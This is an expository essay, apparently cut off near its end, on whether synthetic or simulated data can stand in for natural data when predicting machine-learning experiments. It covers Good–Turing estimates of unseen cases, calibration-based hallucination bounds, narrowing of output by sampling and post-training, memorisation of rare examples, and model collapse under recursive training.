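# Whether simulated or synthetic data can stand in for the statistics of natural data

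## The proposal to model the world's data instead of sampling it

Synthetic data are examples that a trained AI model produces, such as text from a language model or pictures from an image generator. Simulated data come from rules that people have written by hand, such as a physics engine, a graphics engine or a grammar. Natural data are recordings of people or of the world. Developers train neural networks on all three. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, slow and expensive experiments may hold them back. One answer in the debate over automated AI research is a more ambitious use of synthetic or simulated data: a capable enough researcher could build a model of the world's data and work from that instead of collecting more samples from the world.

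### Training, distributions and samples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is the process that sets them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients: an architecture, which fixes the form of the function; a dataset; a task, which comes with a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing on the data; and a learning rule. The usual learning rule is gradient descent. The weights θ start out random. The computer runs examples through the network, works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves all of them a small step in that direction:

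θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here η is the step size and ∇L, the gradient, is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. A language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers judge the model by its test loss, the average error on text it has not seen.

The dataset is a sample from a data distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the world, or some defined source such as the web, produces each possible text or image. Nobody can write that distribution down. Some probability attaches to a given surname turning up next to a given verb on a web page, but the ordinary way to estimate it is to collect pages and count. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on deep learning theory, draws the practical consequence: because the true distribution is unknown, training minimises the average error over the n examples in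 hand,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

in place of the average over everything the world might produce. (Here f is the network, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the right answer and ℓ the error on that one example.) For common cases the two averages lie close together. For a case that the sample happens to miss, the sum has no term at all.

A generator is a network trained to produce new examples like those in its training sample. A language model does this by assigning a probability to every possible next token. It picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model therefore defines a distribution over texts, Q, which can be compared with the natural distribution P. It is easy to draw any number of texts from Q, but they are observations of Q and add no observations of P.

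The same algorithm produces different networks from different data. Part of the reason is the "no free lunch" theorem, which Simon and colleagues summarise as the result that no single learning strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary data. When deep learning works, it must therefore be exploiting features that natural datasets share. One such feature is Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few words are very common and many are rare.

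In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) measured how much the data matter for language models. They took more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training) and plotted each model's loss on one body of text against its loss on other texts and tasks. When they changed one ingredient at a time, a different training corpus moved the whole curve. Even removing the duplicates from one corpus, The Pile, shifted it slightly. Replacing Llama, a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models), with Mamba, which works on quite different principles, hardly moved it. Architecture matters more for how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, which these curves do not show. But two models that reach the same loss on the same data will tend to be good and bad at the same things, which is not true of models with identical code trained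 on different data.

### The argument from experiments

A researcher cannot deduce results from the code if they depend on a distribution that nobody can write down. A common objection to rapid, software-driven AI progress starts from this point, and Davidson presents it in a sceptic's voice in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The sceptic argues that machine learning is empirical: "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." Those experiments take compute. A laboratory can get by with less compute for a while, but past some point any additional or cleverer researchers are all waiting for the same machines. Each advance also takes more experiments than the last, because the easy ideas are found first.

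Davidson does not accept the conclusion. He argues in his note that compute is unlikely to block an acceleration early on, though it could well do so later. The economic evidence does not help settle this, because Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to figures from four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite answers on whether labour can replace compute.

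AI researchers tend to share the sceptic's premise. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and their guesses for the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, despite the 900-fold increase in thinking. One said that robotics is short of real-world data, which would be extremely slow to gather compared with the speed of thinking. Another proposed using the surplus thinking to write training data. Five people from the interviewers' own network are a small and skewed sample, but their emphasis on running time matches what others in the field assume.

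*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) starts from the premise that only implementing an idea reveals whether it works, and tries to avoid that step by using a language model to predict which of two ideas will work better. The system was right 63.6% of the time on 35 ideas that recruited researchers had implemented, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, went further and asked five leading models to predict the actual score after each of 269 changes across eight small machine learning problems. They gave each model the task, the code and the proposed change. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes and accounted for about half the variance in the results. In one of its misses, GPT-6 Astra had proposed a tenfold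 increase in a dog-breed classifier's regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small, and said the change would probably do harm. Opus 5.5 also predicted harm, but the score rose by one standard deviation of the changes measured on that task. Whether a heavier penalty helps depends partly on how much noise the training examples contain, which the code doesn't show.

Bansal and colleagues also tried adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows to the prompt. This helped only Opus 5.5, and only slightly. But 20 rows contain very little information about a distribution, so the result is weak evidence of how much a serious model of the data would help. The team also ran each change only once, so some of the unexplained variance is noise that no predictor could have anticipated.

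No one has a good estimate of how much progress in AI software has come from better data and how much from better algorithms. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host Dwarkesh Patel described an experiment under way to find out. It involves training each year's best algorithms since 2019 on 2026 data, and training the current best algorithms on each year's data. Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that data and algorithms can be separated so cleanly. He thought most of the improvement in the text used for initial training has come from learning how to select and filter it, which he would count as an algorithmic advance. On that view, improving the data is partly a problem of algorithm research, but it still requires experiments, because researchers usually have to train on the text a filter lets through to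 find out whether it is better than another.

### The reply, and its limiting case

Nobody appears to have published the reply to this argument in full. The closest is *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about superhuman AI. It argues that thinking can replace some testing, because a good enough reasoner will often see that earlier observations already contain the answer. Its examples include robots whose controllers learned purely in simulation, and Einstein's general relativity, which accounted for the known movement of Mercury's orbit years before astronomers photographed the 1919 eclipse to test it. The page discusses experiments in general and does not mention modelling a data distribution.

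The strongest version of this reply for machine learning can be reconstructed as follows. The outcome of a training run depends on the architecture, the task, the learning rule, the random starting weights and the data. A researcher has all of these, but not P, the distribution behind the data. Simon and colleagues emphasize that the equations of training are explicit and that anyone can record every weight and gradient. P has strong regularities, and people have already recorded an enormous sample of it. Present language models are rough models of that sample. A more capable researcher could build a much better one, and would need to build it only once. Researchers could then use it to answer every later question about an algorithm, either by drawing fresh examples from it or by calculating the result from the relevant statistics.

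The model would not have to be perfect, either. Simon and colleagues observe that networks in many cases seem to learn from a small set of statistics. If so, a model of the data could be wrong about most things in the world and still get those statistics right. This is the most attractive part of the reply, but also the least finished. In the same paper, they list a theory of natural data as an open problem and remark that data distributions "have defied simple characterization", even though anyone can inspect the individual examples.

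Davidson's note for Forethought takes the general idea to its extreme with a toy example, which he tentatively credits to Greenblatt. An unlimited number of AI researchers could do a network's arithmetic in their heads, simulating computational experiments by thought alone and so replacing compute completely. Davidson says this is not feasible in practice, but the example does show, as he intends, that thought can replace compute in principle.

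It does less for the data. To take a single step of gradient descent, the researchers must work out ∇L, which is an average of slopes over particular examples:

∇L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Every term contains an xᵢ and a yᵢ, and someone has to supply those values, however many people share the multiplication. They can use recorded examples, which is sampling, or make up examples based on their own beliefs about the world. In the second case, the calculation will accurately show what a network would learn from those beliefs. The limiting case therefore answers the sceptic's point about compute but not the point about data.

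The forum post *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* states this difficulty in general terms, arguing that any given data support only so much inference, however long one thinks. For example, a mind trying to discover gravity from four images will fail even with infinite time if the images do not contain the necessary information. How much this weakens the reply depends on what the existing record contains. The text already collected is more than enough to estimate the frequencies of common words. But for things that appear in the record once or never, a model of the data has to extend patterns from elsewhere, and its estimates are only as good as the assumption that those patterns continue.

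### Two jobs and three sources

A stand-in for natural data can be used to train a system that works well on natural data, or to predict what a system trained on natural data would do. Let P be the natural data, Q the stand-in, A(D) the network that algorithm A produces from data D, and R a network's test loss on natural data. For training, Q succeeds if R(A(Q)) is low. For prediction, the researcher wants to know R(A(P)), or at least whether algorithm A would beat algorithm B, which is given by the sign of R(A(P)) − R(B(P)). A low R(A(Q)) is neither necessary nor sufficient for Q to predict that sign correctly.

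The automated researcher in the sceptic's argument needs to make predictions, but much of the evidence that people offer for artificial data is about training. The simulated robots are one example. Greenblatt gives another on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He says that companies train current models in practice environments that look very different from real use, yet the skills carry over, with some help from a small amount of data closer to real use. This is his impression, not a measurement. Even if he is right that an unrealistic stand-in can train a good system, that is no reason to trust forecasts made with the same stand-in.

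A researcher can create stand-ins for natural data by fitting a generator to samples. The generator can then produce as many examples as anyone wants, but it starts from what the samples contained, and repeated training on such output risks model collapse, a loss of quality or variety. A researcher can also write a simulator from rules. This may require no samples, but somebody has to know the rules, and while they are known for a rolling ball, they are not known for how people write letters of complaint.

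The remaining source is a short list of measured statistics. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use only two. The first is how quickly the correlation between pairs of tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and the second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. From these they calculate the scaling exponent, which determines how fast test loss falls as the training data grow. Such a list can be used to make predictions, but it cannot train a model by itself because it contains no examples. Researchers must first measure both statistics on natural text. Building and using a stand-in takes compute, whichever source a researcher chooses.

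How closely synthetic data must match natural data depends on what the data is used for. For example, natural text is bursty, meaning that an unusual word may appear several times in one document and not at all in most others. Experiments in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) linked burstiness, together with a large number of rare classes, to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Transformers trained on data with these properties acquired the ability, but recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, did not. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) states the result a little more cautiously, saying that without such properties the ability emerges after much more training or not at all.

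Suppose someone simulates realistic pictures of ten common objects, evenly mixed. A network trained on them may recognise those objects well in real photographs. But a researcher who used the same pictures to compare a transformer with a recurrent network would probably see no in-context learning in either, and would wrongly conclude that the choice of architecture does not affect it. A stream of meaningless symbols with the right bursts and enough rare items would teach a network nothing about objects or language, but the same comparison would correctly show that architecture affects in-context learning.

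## What a model fitted to samples can know about rare cases

After a developer draws a sample from the natural distribution P to fit a generator Q, no later step collects new natural data. This limits what even a single generator can contain about rare cases, and training further models on its output makes the problem worse.

### Information about the source

The mutual information I(A;B) between two quantities is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. Let W be something unknown in the world, X the data that people collected about it, and Y anything a computer makes out of X. The data processing inequality states that

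I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X)

whatever the computer does, with or without random numbers, as long as Y depends on W only through X. For a generator, the unknown is P itself. The sample depends on P, the model Q depends on the sample, and the generated text depends on Q, so each step can keep or lose information about P but cannot add any.

Real generators rarely depend on the sample alone. Their designers add outside knowledge by choosing an architecture that suits language, and may add more by starting from a model trained on other text, writing a careful prompt or discarding bad outputs. If B stands for these built-in assumptions and outside materials, the inequality becomes I(P;Y) ≤ I(P;(X,B)). Suppose a hospital uses a language model to expand fifty patient records into fifty thousand. The larger set may well be more useful for training, because the model was trained on a great deal of medical text.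 But the larger set contains no more evidence about that hospital's patients than the fifty records and the medical text together.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe this application of the inequality to dispute the conclusion people usually draw from it. They point out that random sampling doesn't avoid the inequality either, because software generates random numbers with a deterministic formula. The whole path from natural data to synthetic data is therefore a single deterministic calculation.

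### Estimating what a sample has missed

The inequality puts no number on the missing part. For that, statisticians use an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose someone draws n words independently, and word i has probability pᵢ. The draws all miss word i with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of the unseen words is

E[M] = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

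Word i turns up exactly once with probability n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. If N₁ is the number of words that turn up exactly once, then

E[N₁] / n = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a 1 in the exponent, which has no practical effect in a large sample. So N₁/n, the number of words seen once divided by the sample size, estimates the probability that the next word will be new. We can also see this without algebra. If we remove one word at random from the sample, the rest will lack that word only if it occurred once, and the chance of picking such a word is N₁/n.

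If 20,000 words occur exactly once in a sample of one million words, then an estimated 20,000/1,000,000, or 2%, of the words in fresh text from the same source would be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites a standard bound on the error of this estimate. For a sample of n words from any distribution, the estimate is, with high probability, within about 1/√n of the true value, up to logarithmic factors. With a million words, 1/√n is 0.1 percentage points.

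The derivation assumes independent draws, but in natural text a rare word tends to recur within the same document. A surname that occurs six times in one article and nowhere else is not counted as a word seen once, even though only one document contains it. Word counts from running text therefore tend to understate how much is new in the next document. More text shrinks the missing share, but slowly. If the number of words seen once grows with the square root of the sample, a hundred times as much text divides the missing share by only ten.

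A researcher can thus learn the size of the gap from the sample itself. The estimate does not reveal which words are in it.

### What fills the gap

A generator trained to predict text well must assign some probability to cases outside its sample. Kalai and Vempala worked out what follows when those cases are arbitrary facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They assume ideal conditions, in which the training documents contain no errors and at most one such fact each, and the world does not change. They also assume that false statements of this type vastly outnumber true ones and that the training data give no reason to prefer one unseen statement over another.

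The model must also be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match natural frequencies. If it generates each of a group of statements with probability z, those statements must on average have probability z in natural text. Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

rate of false statements ≥ N₁/n − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

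where N₁ now counts facts that appear once in n training documents. The last two terms are tiny for large training sets and for facts with many plausible false versions. The reasoning is short. Natural text devotes a share of about N₁/n to facts that the sample missed, so a calibrated model must leave roughly that share for unseen statements. It has no means of picking out the true ones, and since nearly all the candidates are false, so is nearly everything it generates there.

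If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it describes. The same argument predicts few invented references to journal articles, because authors and publishers repeat real references in many places. Invented references must therefore have some other cause, such as a model too small to store all the real ones. The argument predicts no invented statements in arithmetic. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result, under similar assumptions, as an approximate equality between the share of a calibrated model's statements that are false and the probability of the facts missing from its sample.

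A developer can escape the bound by giving up calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments in which deliberately concentrating a model's probability on facts it had learned well reduced its rate of false statements. Kalai and Vempala interpret OpenAI's GPT-4 results similarly, since later training made that model more truthful and less calibrated. Synthetic data from such a model would still misrepresent the natural tail, because a generator that avoids inventions gives the tail too little probability. A calibrated generator gives the tail its natural share but fills it largely with inventions.

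How much made-up facts in synthetic data matter depends on what the data is used for. A system that has to answer questions about real people gets worse if it trains on made-up facts about them. But a researcher who wants to predict how well a new architecture retains facts it has seen once may not need the facts to be true. Invented facts, such as what someone ate for lunch, would work as long as they occur about as often as real ones and vary in the same ways.

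### How sampling and post-training thin the tail further

All of this assumes that people draw text from Q with the probabilities the model assigns. Often they don't. A common setting is a temperature T below 1, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q_T(i) = q(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ q(j)^(1/T)

Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and a hundred others have 0.1% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Squaring gives the common token 0.81 and the hundred rare ones 0.0001 in total, so the rare tokens' combined share after rescaling falls from 10% to about 0.012%. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and gives every other token a probability of zero. With p = 0.9, it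 never picks any of the hundred rare tokens in this example.

These settings make sense because many low-probability tokens are the model's mistakes, not real rare cases. But the cuts compound over a passage. If a model matched natural text perfectly and top-p sampling removed 5% of the probability at every step, the 100-token passages it could still produce would account for 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the probability of natural 100-token passages.

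Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also narrows the output. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word replies to 96 short requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the replies from all models combined. When Parikh asked for any word in English, 46% of the replies were "serendipity".

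Psychologists have asked people similar questions, so Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of people's first responses. When asked for fruits, 14% of people named orange first, while the models named it in 3 of 828 replies. The comparison is rough, since the people were American students around 2004 and had to list as many examples as they could. Their narrow background probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

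Natural word frequencies do not explain the pattern. Parikh calculated that if answers were drawn from the same pool in proportion to each word's frequency in text, the models' favourite would have an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. Even when Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and another 34% were rambutan.

To find out where the narrowing happens, Parikh tested open models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses, reduced the entropy of OLMo 3.1 32B's answers from 3.19 bits (equivalent to about nine equally likely answers) to 1.35 bits (about two and a half). Later stages reduced it only slightly more. Part of the first drop comes from the base model's failure to treat the request as a question, so 3.19 bits overstates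 the variety of its answers. When comparing only the panel's top few answers, the base model already ranked the panel's favourite first in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning thus mostly strengthened existing preferences, but not always. The fine-tuned version produced "serendipity" in 14% of replies, although the base model never produced it in 199 attempts.

Someone who wants synthetic text with a natural spread could sample from a base model at a temperature of 1, or fine-tune a model on natural examples of what they want. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested fine-tuning on answers from three large social surveys. They measured variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. Before fine-tuning, three of their four models had typical match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human respondents.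 With enough human answers to train on, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups toward the human level.

This is good evidence that narrow output is not built into language models, but weaker evidence about the tail. The probability of coincidence is Σ qᵢ², so rare answers hardly affect it. If a distribution's tail consists of many very rare answers that together carry 2% of the probability, deleting the whole tail multiplies every remaining probability by 1/0.98 and raises the coincidence rate by only about 4%. A generator could therefore do very well on this test without producing any rare answers. The remedy also needs a sample of the natural answers, which a stand-in is meant to replace.

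### What rare cases are worth to a learner

Cases that each turn up once in a million examples might seem safe to ignore. Vitaly Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed why ignoring them can be expensive. Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many small groups, such as photographs of one kind of bus from one angle, and supposes that examples of one group reveal nothing about the others. Some groups are so rare that the sample contains one member. From that one example, a learner can't tell whether the group makes up about 1/n of the world, in which case it will probably come up again in a test of similar size, or is so rare that it will never matter. When the distribution has a long tail, enough of these groups are worth learning that the learner should fit all of them. In a simplified form, Feldman's bound is

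error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (number of single examples the learner fails to fit)

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared once.

The Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of the words that a sample contains exactly once as about 2N₂/n, where N₂ is the number of words seen twice and n is the length of the sample in words. If 8,000 words occurred twice in the million-word sample, the 20,000 words seen once would have a total probability of about 1.6%. Suppose a learner has to give each word an arbitrary label. If it got everything right except the unseen words, its error would be about 2%. If it also treated the words it had seen only once as noise, its error would be about 3.6%.

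Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (2020) tested the idea on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They defined the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a network labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. A typical photograph of a cat scores near zero, because a network can learn to label it correctly from the other cat photographs. To avoid retraining once for every example, they trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data and compared the networks trained on a given image with the rest.

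Feldman and Zhang found that removing the highly memorised images from the training data reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number of random images. They also found individual training images that noticeably changed a network's accuracy on one test image, and the two images often looked very similar. Some memorised images had the wrong label. Memorising those brings no benefit, but a learner often cannot tell a wrong label from a rare case.

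A generator that drops rare examples therefore removes training data that a good learner would have used. This could harm prediction more than training, because architectures and learning rules differ in how readily they memorise, and a comparison on data without rare examples doesn't show the advantage of the one that memorises better.

### What computation can add

The data processing inequality is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned chess from only the rules and games against itself and became far stronger than any person. In Shannon's terms, its computation added almost no information to a short set of rules and a short algorithm. Finzi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way to measure information, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of the rules at once. An observer with limited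 computing power can learn a great deal from the results of a calculation that it could not have carried out itself.

To measure this, they propose a quantity they call epiplexity. Consider every program M that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one with the shortest total description:

M* = argmin { |M| + E[log 1/M(X)] }

Here |M| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the number of bits needed to record the data given the program. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, |M*|, and measures how much structure a learner with that much computing power can extract. The remaining bits count as randomness, even if a faster computer could have predicted them.

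Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They started from random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned everything there was to learn from rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, but made no progress on rule 30, which produces apparent chaos. Their loss on rule 54 kept falling slowly during training, because that rule produces patterns that are complicated but partly predictable. All three data sets came from equally short programs and took the same amount of computation to produce, yet only the rule 54 data had much structure that the models could learn. Computing new data from old can therefore help a learner if the calculation is hard to reverse and its results have learnable structure.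 Finzi and colleagues add that high epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure, does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

This shows that synthetic data can be useful, but it does not solve the problem of missing facts. In chess, for example, self-play can reveal the best reply to an opening, because that follows from the rules, but not how often amateurs fall for a certain trap, because that depends on how people play. Measuring how often they do requires records of their games, such as those from the online site Lichess that Finzi and colleagues used in another experiment.

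Finzi and colleagues also suggest that a large enough computer could in principle simulate the processes that create natural data, and that synthetic data could then replace all of it. But the simulation would need a starting state as well as the laws of nature. For example, the surnames in a particular town depend on who moved there, and a computer couldn't calculate that history from general laws unless someone had first recorded enough of the world to start from.

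Many cases lie between these extremes. If one document gives a person's year of birth and another the year of death, a model can infer roughly how long the person lived, even if no document includes that fact. A model that has learned how English builds words can predict "unrepaintable" without having seen it, but it can't predict the name of a new company. Kalai and Vempala note that their bound weakens when facts follow patterns. If someone eats the same lunch every day, for example, a model that learns the habit will make fewer false claims about what that person ate. A more capable researcher would find more such patterns and could deduce more of the tail. It is still unclear how much of the natural tail anyone could deduce this way, and the proposal to model the world's data depends heavily on the answer.

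### What the fall in test loss measures

Generators are also getting better, and test loss shows by how much. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every token in the test text and average the results. The average, also known as log-perplexity or cross-entropy, has two parts:

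test loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even if the model matched P exactly. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model Q is from P and is zero only when they are identical. Since H(P) is the same for every model tested on the same text, any drop in loss reduces KL(P‖Q) by the same amount.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use the measure to compare their models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra and colleagues found that the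 loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigns to the correct next token had been growing by about 2% a year and is now growing by about 17%. In December, Kaplan (2026) published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time.

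The size of the acceleration is less certain than its direction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's test set is small and reports a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts that it is. He also says that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the early part of the curve could look flatter than it should.

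This supports the reply to the sceptic. Models of the data are improving quickly, and because the loss is logarithmic, it rises steeply when a model gives natural text almost no probability. In the million-word example, a model that gave the unseen words a joint share of 0.02% when their true share was 2% would add about 0.07 to its loss per word, nearly half a year's progress at the current rate if words and tokens were the same. But the loss is an average over all tokens, so a fall of 0.07 could just as well come from slightly better guesses about common ones. The loss also measures the base model's probabilities before post-training or any lowering of the temperature, so it may be a poor guide to the text an assistant produces.

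The published curves also don't show how far the models still have to go, because nobody knows H(P), the entropy of the data distribution P. A model working from a limited sample cannot in general reach H(P). For the best possible predictor with a given sample and given prior assumptions, the average remaining distance from P equals the mutual information between P and the next example, given the sample. Better algorithms can reduce a model's distance to that level, but only new observations can reduce it further. OpenAI's test set is probably a best case for better algorithms, because it consists of code, and much of a line of code can be deduced from the lines around it. A model could deduce much less in a test set of what people ate for lunch.

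## How repeated training on generated data loses rare cases

A generator fitted to natural data leaves out some rare cases and invents others. If a developer then fits a second generator to the first one's output, the second learns only from that output, which contains no sign that any cases are missing. Much of the worry about synthetic data goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper about what happens when developers repeat this step many times.

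### The replacement loop

In its simplest form, the loop runs as follows:

1. Collect n natural examples.
2. Fit a generator to them.
3. Draw n new examples from the generator and throw the old ones away.
4. Fit a new generator to the new examples and go back to step 3.

Shumailov and colleagues also write down a more general version, in which each new training set comes from a mixture:

p(next) = α · p(latest model) + β · p(previous data) + γ · p(original data)

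The three weights add up to 1. The mathematical results are for the case α = 1, in which each generation learns only from the previous generation's output. Keeping or adding real data changes the outcome considerably.

They name three sources of error. The main one is that samples are finite, so a rare case can be missing from a round by chance. The second is that the family of models may be too limited to match the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two equal peaks will peak in the valley between them, however much data there is. On its own, this error arises only in the first round, because a bell curve can exactly match the output of another bell curve. The third is imperfect training. Gradient descent and the choice of loss favour some solutions over others, even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

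The sampling method can add further error. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that in diffusion models, a common type of image generator, stopping sampling slightly early (truncation) is enough by itself to make successive generations of models drift away from the real data.

### A word that occurs once

Suppose a word occurs once in a natural sample of n words, and the generator reproduces the frequencies in that sample. It gives the word a probability of 1/n, so a new sample of n words contains it once on average. The chance that the new sample does not contain it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻¹, or about 37%, when n is large.

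To follow the word through later rounds, we can treat each occurrence as the start of a family line. In the next sample it leaves k copies of itself with a probability of about e⁻¹/k!, the Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. Let q be the chance that a line starting from one occurrence has died out after a given number of rounds. For it to have died out one round later, all k of the lines that start from its copies must die out in the rounds that remain, which happens with probability qᵏ. Adding up over all values of k gives

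q(next) = Σ (e⁻¹/k!) qᵏ = exp(q − 1)

Starting from q = 0, the formula gives about 37% after one round, 53% after two, 63% after three, 84% after ten and 98% after a hundred. The limit is 100%, because 1 is the only value of q that the formula leaves unchanged.

In the earlier example of a million-word sample, 20,000 words occurred once. After three rounds about 12,500 of them would be gone, along with about 3,100 of the 8,000 words that occurred twice. A larger natural sample would contain more words, but those that occurred only once would disappear just as fast.

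Random sampling favours no word over another, so the expected number of occurrences of each word stays at one in every round. After ten rounds, the 16% of words that survive therefore occur about six times each on average. The total probability of all the original rare words stays about the same, so checking only that total would miss the disappearance of most of them. The loop distorts the frequencies of the surviving words as well as removing the others.

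More common words last much longer. A word that starts with c occurrences disappears only if all c lines die out, which happens with probability q to the power c. When the number of rounds, r, is large, this is roughly exp(−2c/r). A word with 100 occurrences has about a 14% chance of being gone after 100 rounds, but almost no chance of being gone after ten. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved bounds of this form in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* and concluded that the time it takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its original count.

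Population geneticists have studied the same process for about a century. In their Wright–Fisher model, each generation of a fixed-size population is a random sample, with replacement, of the previous generation's genes, and rare variants vanish by chance. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) explains how this process corresponds to the training of generative models on their own output. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025), Benati, Londei and colleagues used the same mathematics to calculate when the first case disappears, given only the sample size and the starting probabilities. They then trained a small neural network to predict a random sequence with 30 possible states and repeatedly retrained it on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples per round. Over 100 repetitions, the first state vanished after 311 rounds on average,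 and the spread of times closely matched the formula.

For ordinary text, the best test comes from Le (2026), *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*. Le trained a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from either *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick*, then replaced the training text with the model's own output twelve times. After the twelfth round, about four-fifths of the rare words (those outside the book's thousand most frequent) had disappeared, and the Darwin model was producing phrases such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." A calculation that used only word frequencies and chance predicted the surviving share of rare words to within 0.03 at every round. For a model this simple, chance almost completely explains the loss of rare words, which is a separate problem from the bad grammar.

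### A bell curve refitted a hundred times

The same thing happens to continuous quantities such as height or brightness. Take a Gaussian, or bell curve, with variance σ². Draw n points from it, and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the observed points most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own mean:

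s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

This variance estimate is slightly too small on average, because the points lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Its expected value is σ²(n − 1)/n, so with 100 points the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

The effect on rare values is much larger. With the variance at 37% of its original size, the standard deviation is at about 61%, so a value that was three standard deviations from the centre is now about five away. If the centre stayed fixed, the chance of a value at least that extreme would fall from about 1 in 370 to less than 1 in a million. But each refit also shifts the centre by a random amount, and after 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it began.

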